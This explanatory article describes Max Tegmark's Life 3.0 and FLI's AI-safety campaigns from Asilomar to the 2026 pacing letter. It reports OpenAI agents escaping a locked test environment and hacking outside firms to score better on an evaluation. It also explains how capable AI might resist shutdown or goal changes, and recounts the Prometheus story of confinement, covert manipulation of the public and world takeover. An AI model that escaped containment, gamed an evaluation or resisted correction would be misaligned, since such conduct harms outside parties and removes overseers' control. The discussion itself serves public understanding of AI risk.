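# Michael Shermer's Science Salon Interview with Max Tegmark on Life 3.0

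## The episode, its host and its guest

Michael Shermer interviewed Max Tegmark on Science Salon about Tegmark's August 2017 book, *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Science Salon was the interview series of the Skeptics Society, an American organisation that promotes science and critical thinking. Shermer founded the Society and hosts the series, now called The Michael Shermer Show. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In the book he asks what would happen to humans if machines became more intelligent than them, and what people should do beforehand.

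No recording, transcript or page of notes from the interview has been found, so its date, length and topics are unknown. The episode directory in Play Podcasts' *The Michael Shermer Show* and the newsletter archive of Skeptic, the Society's magazine, together list other conversations for every episode number from 1 (November 2015) to 55 (February 2019). The interview may still have been released without a number, or after episode 55. Shermer released his question-and-answer sessions unnumbered, and he sometimes released recordings long after he made them. He talked with the television presenter Bill Nye in December 2016, for example, but the podcast came out in March 2018. The interview could be confused with an episode of Data Skeptic (2017), a different show with a similar name, which carried an excerpt from the audiobook of *Life 3.0* that December.

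The content of their conversation is therefore unavailable, but both men's views can be found elsewhere. Tegmark discussed the book on public radio in Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), then with the author and podcaster Sam Harris (2017) four days later, and kept giving interviews about it well into 2018. Shermer had a monthly column where he could set out his own views.

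### Science Salon

According to Skeptic, Shermer hosted the Society's Distinguished Science Lecture Series from 1992 to 2015, much of it at the California Institute of Technology. The salons followed that series, starting in November 2015 with the Harvard physicist Lisa Randall on dark matter and the extinction of the dinosaurs. The early salons were in-person evening events. For the second, the Society brought Richard Feynman's restored van so that guests could be photographed with it, and in January 2017 it urged newsletter readers to buy tickets in advance because seating was limited. That May, Shermer held a remote conversation with the magician Derren Brown.

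In March 2018 the Society announced that Science Salon was now a podcast. Shermer had released 17 numbered episodes in a little over two years, and he released another 38 in the next twelve months. They ran from 46 minutes to two hours. The blurb in Digital Podcast's *Science Salon* places the series in the tradition of the Enlightenment salons, the private gatherings where eighteenth-century writers and philosophers argued about ideas.

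Most guests had a new book, which Shermer used as the basis for the conversation. The notes that Play Podcasts reproduces for the 2018 episodes give a fair idea of how he did this. With Rachel Kleinfeld, who had written about violence in failing states, he began with her argument and her upbringing in Alaska and ended by asking which parts of government colonists should take to Mars. He also raised Mars with the astrobiologist Charles Cockell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. When Neil deGrasse Tyson came on to discuss astrophysics and the military, Shermer challenged him on whether scarce resources cause wars and on when scientists go too far in building weapons of mass destruction. Shermer also invited critics. After the philosopher Colin McGinn publicly attacked one of his columns, on consciousness, free will and God, Shermer asked him onto the show to argue it out. The two recorded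 a second conversation soon afterwards.

Artificial intelligence came up repeatedly on the show. In December 2018, Shermer and the astronomer Martin Rees talked about AI as one of several threats to humanity, and about a future in which humanity's descendants are sentient machines. A month later, Shermer asked the security expert Bruce Schneier what the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, could teach people about a coming "AI apocalypse". The closest documented counterpart to the Tegmark interview is Skeptic's *Michael Shermer with Stuart Russell*, recorded on 14 February 2020. Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had just written *Human Compatible*, about keeping control of intelligent machines. Skeptic's *AI SciFi*, a later episode with the physicist and novelist David Brin, discussed the open letter from Tegmark's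 institute, FLI, calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and the principles from FLI's Asilomar conference.

### Michael Shermer

Shermer is the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, which he and the Society launched in 1992. Edge's *Michael Shermer* also lists a fellowship at Chapman University and popular books, including *Why People Believe Weird Things* and *The Believing Brain*. These books examine how intelligent people come to hold beliefs that the evidence does not support. He wrote the "Skeptic" column in *Scientific American* for 18 years, until January 2019. His April 2017 column was about what he called the principle of proportionality, the rule that one should prefer the more probable explanation to a less probable one.

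He combines that rule with optimism. In *The Moral Arc* he argued that science and reason have moved societies towards justice and freedom, and the title of Quillette's *The Skeptical Optimist* (2018) refers to this combination. He is warier of promised transformations. *Heavens on Earth*, published in January 2018, examines the search for immortality and utopia, including radical life extension, cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) and copying minds into computers. By then he had also addressed the fear of AI in a column titled "Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet", collected in Scientific American's *Michael Shermer*. His magazine's newsletter carried a different view in November 2017, when it sent out an article by Matthew Graves on why people should worry about machines far more intelligent than any human.

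### Max Tegmark

Tegmark came to AI from cosmology. He grew up in Stockholm, earned a physics degree at the Royal Institute of Technology there and left Sweden in 1990 for the University of California, Berkeley. Commonwealth Club's *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) dates his master's degree to 1992 and his doctorate to 1994. He then taught at the University of Pennsylvania and moved to MIT in 2004. He has written more than 200 publications, according to World Science Festival's *Max Tegmark*, and now does research in machine learning as well as physics.

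Tegmark had made large and contested claims before he wrote about AI. In his first popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), he argued that physical reality is itself a mathematical structure, rather than just something mathematics describes. He is also scientific director of the Foundational Questions Institute, which focuses on the basic problems of physics. In Singularity Weblog's *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0*, an interview from June 2018, he said that people give meaning to the universe, rather than the other way around. On that view, if all conscious life were lost, meaning would be lost too.

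Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and its conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar brought AI researchers together to discuss safety. The institute's work has since become more political. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark, the institute's president, six months after the call for a pause and observed that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster since then.

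Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* made the *New York Times* bestseller list, as the host of Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0* noted when Tegmark visited Arizona State University. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the futurist Ray Kurzweil all praised the book.

### Three stages of life

The title *Life 3.0* comes from Tegmark's classification of life into stages. He defines life broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, so it doesn't have to involve cells or carbon. He borrows the terms "hardware" and "software" from computing. An organism's hardware is the matter that makes up its body, and its software is the knowledge and skill it uses to process information from its senses and decide what to do. The stages differ in which of the two a living thing can redesign during its lifetime.

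A bacterium is Life 1.0. Some bacteria can sense sugar concentration and swim by rotating tiny filaments called flagella. If the concentration is lower than it was a few seconds ago, the bacterium reverses the rotation and changes direction. This simple algorithm works, but the bacterium did not learn it and cannot improve it. Its DNA determines both the rule and the body, and a better rule spreads only if a mutant with it reproduces more than its neighbours.

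Human beings are Life 2.0. A newborn cannot speak any language, but an adult may speak three, all of which were, in Tegmark's terms, installed after birth. He estimates that the connections in a human brain store roughly 100 terabytes of information, while human DNA stores about one gigabyte, so most of what a person knows could not have been inherited through the genes. Culture also allows one person's discovery to spread to millions of others without any change in their bodies. Human hardware, though, stays more or less as evolution left it, and nobody can decide to have a brain a thousand times larger.

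*Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'* (Johnson, 2026) describes Life 3.0 as a technological stage at which life can design both its software and its hardware. An example would be an AI system that rewrites its own code, then designs and builds the processors to run the new version. When Tegmark wrote the book, he believed that no such life yet existed on Earth but that it might arrive within the century.

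Tegmark admits that the borders between the stages are blurred. Mice learn a good deal in a lifetime, but without language most of it dies with them, and he suggests calling them Life 1.1. People with pacemakers and artificial knees might count as 2.1. These blurred borders do little harm to the scheme, which describes how fast a form of life can change. Bacteria change over many generations, humans over years of schooling, and machines at whatever speed engineering allows. A biologist may reasonably object that a computer program is not a form of life, but Tegmark's argument about what such a program could do doesn't depend on calling it one.

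### Intelligence, from chess to superintelligence

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He chose a broad definition because researchers do not agree on a narrower one and because he wanted one that would apply to both brains and machines. The definition does not require consciousness or good character, so a system can be highly intelligent while pursuing a goal that nobody else shares.

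IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, illustrates the definition. Winning at chess is a complex goal, so Deep Blue had a kind of intelligence, and at chess it had more than any human. Yet it could not have beaten a small child at noughts and crosses, because it could play only chess. Tegmark calls this narrow intelligence. DeepMind's Atari system was a little broader, since it learned to play dozens of old video games to a human standard or better.

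Intelligence defined this way therefore has no single scale like IQ. If one program plays only chess and another plays only Go, there is no sensible answer to which is more intelligent, since each succeeds at one goal and fails at the other. Tegmark does allow one system to be called more intelligent than another if it is at least as good at every goal and better at one or more. Many pairs, including Deep Blue and the child, cannot be ranked by this test.

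The word "complex" is a weak point in the definition. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, and Tegmark does not say how complex a goal must be to count. He treats ability as a matter of degree and thinks arguing over borderline cases is a waste of time. That seems reasonable for his purposes, because the systems he worries about are far from borderline.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as a human. People often call this "human-level" AI, which understates it. Computers have long outdone people at arithmetic and at storing and retrieving facts, so a system that matched humans even at its weakest task would already far exceed them at many others. AGI is defined by the range of tasks a system can do and Life 3.0 by the ability to redesign itself, so a machine could in principle be one without being the other. Tegmark connects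 them by observing that designing AI systems is itself a cognitive task, so an AGI could do it.

Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. A modern chess engine plays chess far beyond the human level but is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic decline of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into general use with a 2002 paper. It is much narrower than "disaster". The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but it doesn't meet the definition because Europe recovered. Many of the harms people feared from AI in 2017 fell short of it too. In the week Tegmark appeared on Science Friday, Musk and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies asked the United Nations to guard against the misuse of autonomous weapons, which could kill a great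 many people without permanently ending civilization. Tegmark also writes about such weapons, lost jobs and computer-assisted courts, but he reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that would kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover.

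## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences and the beneficial-AI movement

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark and his fellow organisers wanted the people building AI to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists, and to agree on research that would increase the technology's benefits and avoid its dangers. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the programme and guest list. DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the organising committee, as did Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google. Nearly 80 people appear in the group photograph, including Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Sam Harris and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI later that year. Jaan Tallinn, a founder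 of Skype, funded the meeting, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH.

The guests spent one three-hour session on each of four subjects: jobs and the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, whether an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability as AI systems design better ones) was science or fiction, and the law. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. Researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy also had plenty to discuss. The legal session, for example, started with self-driving cars. The organisers wrote that if these cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

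FLI kept journalists out so that people would speak candidly. It also announced "Chatham House Rules", which normally let guests repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. In San Juan, however, nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how much the guests disagreed, and accounts of the consensus come from FLI and attendees.

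The public result was an open letter, which had circulated at the conference, according to a participant from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's group at Oxford. FLI published it on 11 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. A day later, the news report *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported hundreds of scientists and entrepreneurs. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gives more than eight thousand signatories, which is consistent with the letter having stayed open for signing.

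In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes the open letter more boldly than FLI did at the time. He writes that the consensus redefined the goal of AI from undirected intelligence to beneficial intelligence. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, summarised the letter for FLI as an argument that it was timely to research how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. A scientist could agree with that and mean only that safety deserved some funding. Tegmark's stronger wording did not win formal support until Asilomar, two years later.

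Ten days after the conference ended, FLI announced that Musk would donate $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he explained that leading researchers were saying AI safety was important, and that he agreed with them. FLI planned to award $6 million of the donation in a first round, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that became the co-funder. Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure* reported that Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million.

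That July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, and that FLI would give them about $7 million over three years. The average award was about $190,000, and Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported that the largest was $1.5 million. One team planned to teach AI systems what people prefer by having them observe body language, and another planned to build a system that could explain its decisions. FLI's page *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a larger figure, but it matches the sum of the two donations, so it doesn't contradict the $7 million awarded in July.

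### Asilomar and its 23 principles

FLI held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in early January 2017. Many of the same people came, and this time FLI wanted the guests to agree on principles. Tegmark moderated a panel on superintelligence whose members, listed in Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017), included Musk, Hassabis, Russell, Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers.

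The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers and guests wrote the principles. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports on how society should manage AI, looked for overlap and wrote a draft list. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups argued over each principle, wrote new ones and sometimes produced several versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and kept only those with support from at least 90% of participants, which left 23 principles. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious.

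The 90% threshold was high, but the voters were FLI's invited guests, not a representative sample of AI researchers. The threshold also applied to each principle separately. Different guests could have rejected different principles, so 90% support for each does not mean that 90% supported the whole list. Such a rule also favours wording that people can accept for different reasons.

The principles fall into three groups. Five concern research issues, such as what researchers should aim at and how competing teams should behave. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five concern longer-term issues, which are closest to the subject of Tegmark's book.

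### What "beneficial AI" means

Under the first Asilomar principle, which defines the movement, the goal of AI research should be "to create not undirected intelligence, but beneficial ...", as reprinted in the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). Beneficial AI is therefore AI developed for benefit and safety as well as capability. The second principle is that whoever invests in AI should also fund research on using it well, including how to make systems that resist hacking and do what their owners want, and how to increase prosperity through automation without depriving people of income and purpose.

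None of this requires anyone to stop developing AI. A company could sign both principles and double its spending on more capable systems, as long as it also funded safety work. That helps explain how the founders of DeepMind could organise the first conference while running one of the most ambitious AI laboratories in the world. The beneficial-AI movement began with the view that researchers were neglecting half of their job, whereas people who call for a halt to AI research think some systems should not exist yet, or at all.

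Members of the beneficial-AI movement disagreed about which problem had been neglected. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist, chose the principle on value alignment, making a system's goals match human values. She thought robots would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do" rather than revolt, so people had to specify the right thing. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, was more worried about "stupid AI" in weapons that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thought that an unequal and violent society was more likely to misuse the technology. The word "beneficial" is broad enough to cover all three concerns, so it doesn't help people decide which to fund.

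### Two principles about very capable machines

Under the one-sentence Capability Caution principle, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Anyone who signs it agrees not to plan as though machines will never match or exceed humans, but doesn't have to believe that they will, give a date, or spend anything. The principle doesn't define what makes an assumption "strong".

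Two signatories read it in nearly opposite ways. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it because he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But it bothered him because it seemed to him to hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he thought distracted from nearer problems such as lost jobs, or a terrorist who programs an AI system to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, who directed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, wanted to go further. He argued that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers plan for the worst case, and that no harm would follow if they were wrong.

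Weld has the better reading of the text. The principle says not to assume a ceiling, which doesn't mean assuming there isn't one. Yampolskiy's argument also leaves out that money and attention spent preparing for the worst case are not available for the problems on Weld's list. His comparison with cryptography is still a good reason to do some of that preparation, since a safeguard designed for weak systems may fail against strong ones.

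The principle on recursive self-improvement goes further, requiring strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. A signatory therefore accepts that ordinary engineering care is not enough for such systems. But the principle does not forbid building them, and it does not specify what the measures are, who imposes them, or who checks that they are followed.

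The word "designed" leaves another gap. A company might use AI to write code and run experiments for its next model, while its engineers choose the projects and approve the results. No single system there was designed to rewrite itself, but the company may still be improving its AI faster and faster. Read strictly, the principle might not apply, even though the danger it addresses is present.

### Principles that bind nobody

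A company can sign all 23 principles and break any of them without penalty, but FLI says on its page *Asilomar AI Principles* that people widely regard them as formative for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. California offers some support for this claim. The 2023 resolution quotes the principles in full, and an analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes them as encouragement for AI tools that improve people's lives. There is some value in giving officials a starting text that experts have already debated. However, a concurrent resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and places no duty on AI companies, so the principles remained non-binding.

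Progress on the arms-race principle has also been slow. In September 2026, more than nine years after Asilomar, ministers and United Nations officials at a forum that FLI co-sponsored were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Tegmark no longer argues that voluntary commitments are enough. In February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that people should not have to depend on a company's own policy for their safety and basic rights, and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. It is probably fairest to say that the principles gave people a shared vocabulary, and that nobody should have expected them to restrain a company with a strong reason to ignore them.

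### From research grants to a prohibition

When FLI awarded its grants in 2015, Tegmark described a race between the growing power of the technology and "the growing wisdom with which we ...", which needed to keep up. People can help it keep up by funding work on managing the technology, as FLI did then, or by slowing the technology down, which FLI began to ask for in March 2023.

The 2023 open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It did not ask them to stop other AI research. Silicon Valley did not heed the letter, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) observed.

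FLI's next appeal, on 22 October 2025, had no time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000. The coalition had also changed since 2015, when it included the founders of DeepMind. Hardin's press release for the new statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), first names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, a former US national security advisor and a former president of Ireland.

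Even the 2025 statement would allow AI research that isn't aimed at superintelligence, such as work on medical imaging or translation. But a company trying to build superintelligence cannot support the statement and continue as before, although it could have signed everything FLI produced in 2015 and 2017. The statement also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to wait until scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas the Asilomar principles let them proceed as long as they took care.

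### The 2026 pacing proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Nolan (2026) reported the next day, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

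A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI also endorsed the employees' aim and said it expected that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

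These proposals are much weaker than FLI's. The 2023 letter called for an immediate pause, and the 2025 statement called for a ban with conditions for lifting it. The employees asked for the ability to slow down but left open when anyone should use it, so development continues until someone decides to. A supporter of the 2025 statement could reasonably object that companies under commercial pressure will always decide it is too early.

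The employees' approach addresses a problem that a petition cannot solve. The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline is a situation in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and may make nobody safer. A company will accept a limit more readily if it can check that its competitors are keeping to it, and a government can provide that assurance more easily than the companies can. One of the Asilomar research principles had already called on competing teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In 2026, employees of those teams were asking Washington to help make such cooperation possible.

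## Tegmark's case for preparing for superintelligence

The scientists who signed the Asilomar principles agreed not to assume a ceiling on what AI could do. Tegmark's own reasons for expecting a high ceiling, and for worrying about it, are in *Life 3.0*. They amount to five premises:

1. Intelligence is information processing, and it does not depend on biological material.
2. Nothing known in physics caps it at the human level.
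3. An AI system that can do AI research could improve itself quickly.
4. A very capable system will pursue whatever goals it has.
5. Those goals need not be the same as people's goals.

### Why a machine could surpass people

Tegmark compares computation to waves to explain why he thinks intelligence doesn't depend on biology. A physicist can work out how a wave behaves without knowing which substance it travels through, and a programmer can work out what a program will do without knowing what its chip is made of. If thinking is a kind of computation, neurons and transistors can both do it. Someone who believes that only living brains can be conscious could still accept this, because Tegmark's definition of intelligence doesn't require consciousness.

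Tegmark's case against a human-level cap relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of the most computing a lump of matter could do. In 2017 the best computers were about 33 orders of magnitude below that limit. Closing the gap would take about 110 doublings, or more than two centuries at one doubling every two years. This shows that hardware could still improve greatly, but not that anyone knows how to use it to create intelligence.

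The claim about self-improvement comes from a 1965 argument by the British mathematician Irving Good. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, a magazine reprint of the opening of *Life 3.0*, includes the argument. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

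That word is too strong, because Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last but no estimate of how large each improvement will be. If every redesign makes a system 50% better, ten redesigns make it about 58 times better. If the first redesign adds 50% of the original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system never reaches even twice its original ability. Tegmark needs only the weaker claim that a rapid rise could happen. Tegmark (2017) also includes a section on slow takeoffs, in which AI improves gradually and several groups share power.

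### What follows and what doesn't

If the five premises are true, superintelligence is possible, it might arrive with little warning, and it might act against people's interests. Tegmark adds that people can't rely on learning from mistakes. They learned to manage fire by having fires and then inventing the fire extinguisher, but a mistake with superintelligence could be permanent. Research on controlling it may also take decades. So it makes sense to prepare, even for someone who thinks the danger is fairly small.

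These premises don't show that disaster is likely. A machine's goals "need not" match people's, but they might. Estimating the chance of disaster would require knowing how likely people are to build such a machine, how fast it would improve and how often attempts to give it the right goals would fail, and the premises include none of this. When the Michael Dukakis Institute asked Tegmark in December 2017 whether people should fear AI, he replied that he hadn't called his book "Doom and Gloom 3.0".

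### Competence with the wrong goals

Tegmark is much more worried about a machine that is very good at achieving something people don't want than about one that comes to hate its makers, as dangerous robots usually do in films. His example is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensor detects a hot engine, its computer calculates which way the target is moving, and its fins keep turning it towards the heat. The missile has no anger and no idea what an aeroplane is, but it endangers the pilot it is chasing whether or not machines can really have goals.

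A goal in this sense is a pattern in behaviour. If the pilot turns left, the missile turns left too, and the easiest way to predict its path is to assume that it is trying to hit him. Machines can also learn goal-directed behaviour. On Ask A Biologist, Tegmark described a program that learned to make a stick figure walk. The program received the angles of the figure's joints and a reward point whenever the figure moved forward a little. It had no examples or concept of walking.

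People also do a lot of harm without malice. Tegmark asks readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project and finding an anthill in the valley they are about to flood. They don't hate ants, but the ants drown anyway. He wants to avoid putting humanity in the ants' position.

An ordinary task can also produce goals that nobody asked for, such as self-preservation, curiosity and acquiring resources. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes a game in which a robot scores points only by bringing sheep to a barn before a wolf eats them. If the robot plans ahead, it will avoid a bomb on the field, because it can't rescue more sheep once it has been blown up. It will also explore, because it might find a shortcut, and it will pick up a potion that lets it run faster.

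These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with some other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any ambitious goal would produce them. A person with an off switch threatens the score in much the same way as the bomb. The argument applies only to a system that can plan and that understands what would happen if someone switched it off. The missile has a goal but can do neither, so it won't try to stop an engineer from dismantling it.

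### The three parts of goal alignment

Tegmark divides goal alignment, which means matching an AI system's goals to people's, into three tasks: getting the system to learn those goals, adopt them and retain them.

Learning what people want is hard because they rarely say all of it. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible may arrive covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. To do what he meant, the car would have had to account for his unstated concern for comfort, the law and other people on the road. Researchers hope that AI can infer such concerns from what people do, but behaviour is a poor guide when people are tired, mistaken or weak-willed.

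A system could understand human goals perfectly and still not adopt them, just as a con artist can know exactly what his victim wants. Timing makes it harder to give a system the right goals. An early system may be too simple to understand the goals its makers want to give it, while a later one may be capable enough to stop them from changing the goals it already has. The later system would have an instrumental reason to resist, because a robot meant to rescue sheep will rescue fewer of them if somebody reprograms it to look after goats. The makers can still correct the system between those two stages, but that period might be very short in a fast intelligence explosion.

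Tegmark doubts that an AI will easily retain its goals, although the same reasoning suggests that it would protect them. As it learns more about the world, it may discover that its goal no longer makes sense. He imagines an AI whose makers tell it to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It encourages kindness and churchgoing until it learns enough about the brain to conclude that souls do not exist. Nobody can say what it should do next, and its makers might have written other goals in terms that turn out to be just as confused. Tegmark thinks humans offer a precedent, because evolution gave them desires that led to reproduction, but they invented contraception once they were clever enough.

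### The tale of the Omega Team

*Life 3.0* opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. The team has built an AI called Prometheus, which is worse than humans at many things but extremely good at programming AI systems. The team chose that skill because it accepts Good's argument. Its members also believe that if they don't succeed first, someone less idealistic will.

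They launch Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday, having told their families that they are on a company retreat. It runs on computers that hold a copy of much of the web but have no internet connection. Prometheus finishes its first redesign by 10 a.m. By 2 p.m. the team has version 5.0, which far exceeds its performance targets, and by nightfall it has version 10.0. The improvements get larger, but they don't come more quickly. The first redesign takes an hour, and the next three take an average of 80 minutes each. Tegmark has to assume that better software keeps producing large gains on the same machines, without long waits for training or new chips.

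Next the team needs money. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings and labelling images. Prometheus can do about half the categories of task acceptably, so it writes a small program for each one. The team earns more than $2 for every dollar it spends renting Amazon's computers, and customers pay after about eight hours, so its money doubles three times a day. This growth stops when the team earns about $1 million a day, because earning more would attract attention.

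The story doesn't give a starting sum, but the arithmetic works. Four doublings between Friday night and Sunday morning multiply the money by 16, so about $20,000 would be enough. It is harder to believe that Amazon would overlook thousands of accounts in the names of invented people.

Computer games look like the obvious next business, and the team expects to turn $1 million of computing into $250 million within eight days, or about eight doublings. A cybersecurity specialist talks the others out of it because a game needs full access to the player's computer, and Prometheus might escape through it. In the full text of the book, the team also considers having Prometheus hack companies for inside information and trade on it, but rejects the idea because it might draw attention.

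The specialist's caution reflects how the team confines Prometheus. The main system can only send messages and documents to a computer the team controls. The Mechanical Turk programs run inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. The transcription program, for example, receives one audio file and produces one text document. The team then wipes the memory and reinstalls the program. This confinement works only if the box has no flaws and its output is harmless.

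Engineers can at least test the first condition. The second looks doubtful within the story itself, because Prometheus has a great deal of influence outside its box without ever leaving it. The team decides that text and films pose no risk of a breakout, then lets Prometheus use them to change politics worldwide. It also follows a growth plan that Prometheus wrote and that nobody on the team could have produced.

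On Sunday night the team watches its first film, an animated comedy that uses up most of that day's $1 million. A streaming site opens the following Friday with three series, and viewers pay 49 cents an episode after a free first one. Within a month the site's revenue is $10 million a day. After three months it has overtaken Netflix, and its revenue is more than $100 million a day. Tegmark assumes that an AI can learn what moves people from films, books and reviews, and that reporters will believe a cover story about independent producers in faraway towns.

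The move into physical technology is slower. The team won't let Prometheus control robots, so it hires scientists and engineers at several sites and sends them research reports, pretending that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Within two years they have built better computer hardware than anyone else, which the team keeps for Prometheus. Companies that the team secretly owns sell new batteries, solar panels and medicines. Human research takes years because so many experiments fail, and Tegmark assumes that Prometheus can avoid most of those failures by reasoning. That is a big assumption for a cancer drug, which has to be tested in patients.

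Finally the team takes over the world. Within a year of the launch it opens free news channels without advertising, and it spends about a year winning people's trust before it starts to persuade them. Voters come to support a programme of democracy, free trade, open borders, socially responsible companies and cuts to taxes, social services and military spending. Most of these policies weaken national governments. The team's companies then take over the services that governments have stopped providing. This costs relatively little. According to Nautilus, the poorest half of humanity had been earning only about 4% of global income, so doubling their earnings would cost another 4%. An international charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, gradually becomes a world government. Tegmark's scenario depends on governments, armies and rival companies responding too late, and on the team keeping its secret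 for several years despite a very large payroll.

Tegmark's story has so many steps that it is unlikely to come true as written. If self-improvement, fundraising, confinement, media, technology and politics each had an independent 80% chance of going to plan, the whole plan would succeed about one time in four. This is a good reason not to read the story as a forecast, but it matters less for Tegmark's premises, since a superintelligence could give its owners power in other ways. Even though Prometheus does what the team asks throughout, the story ends with a few unelected people running the planet, and Tegmark doesn't reveal what they plan to do with it.

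### Twelve futures

Tegmark then considers what might come afterwards. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, briefly describes the book's twelve futures, which differ most in who holds control. Several include cyborgs, who are part human and part machine, and uploads, which are human minds running on computers.

| Future | Who holds control | What happens |
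|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | AI | AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Protector god | AI | AI helps people while staying hidden |
| Gatekeeper | AI, over one matter | AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence |
| Zookeeper | AI | AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| Conquerors | AI | AI gets rid of humanity |
| Descendants | AI | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs |
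| Enslaved god | Humans | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces |
| 1984 | Humans | A surveillance state bans certain AI research |
| Reversion | Humans | People return to a pre-technological life, like the Amish |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | They abolish property and guarantee everyone an income |
| Libertarian utopia | No single group | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights |
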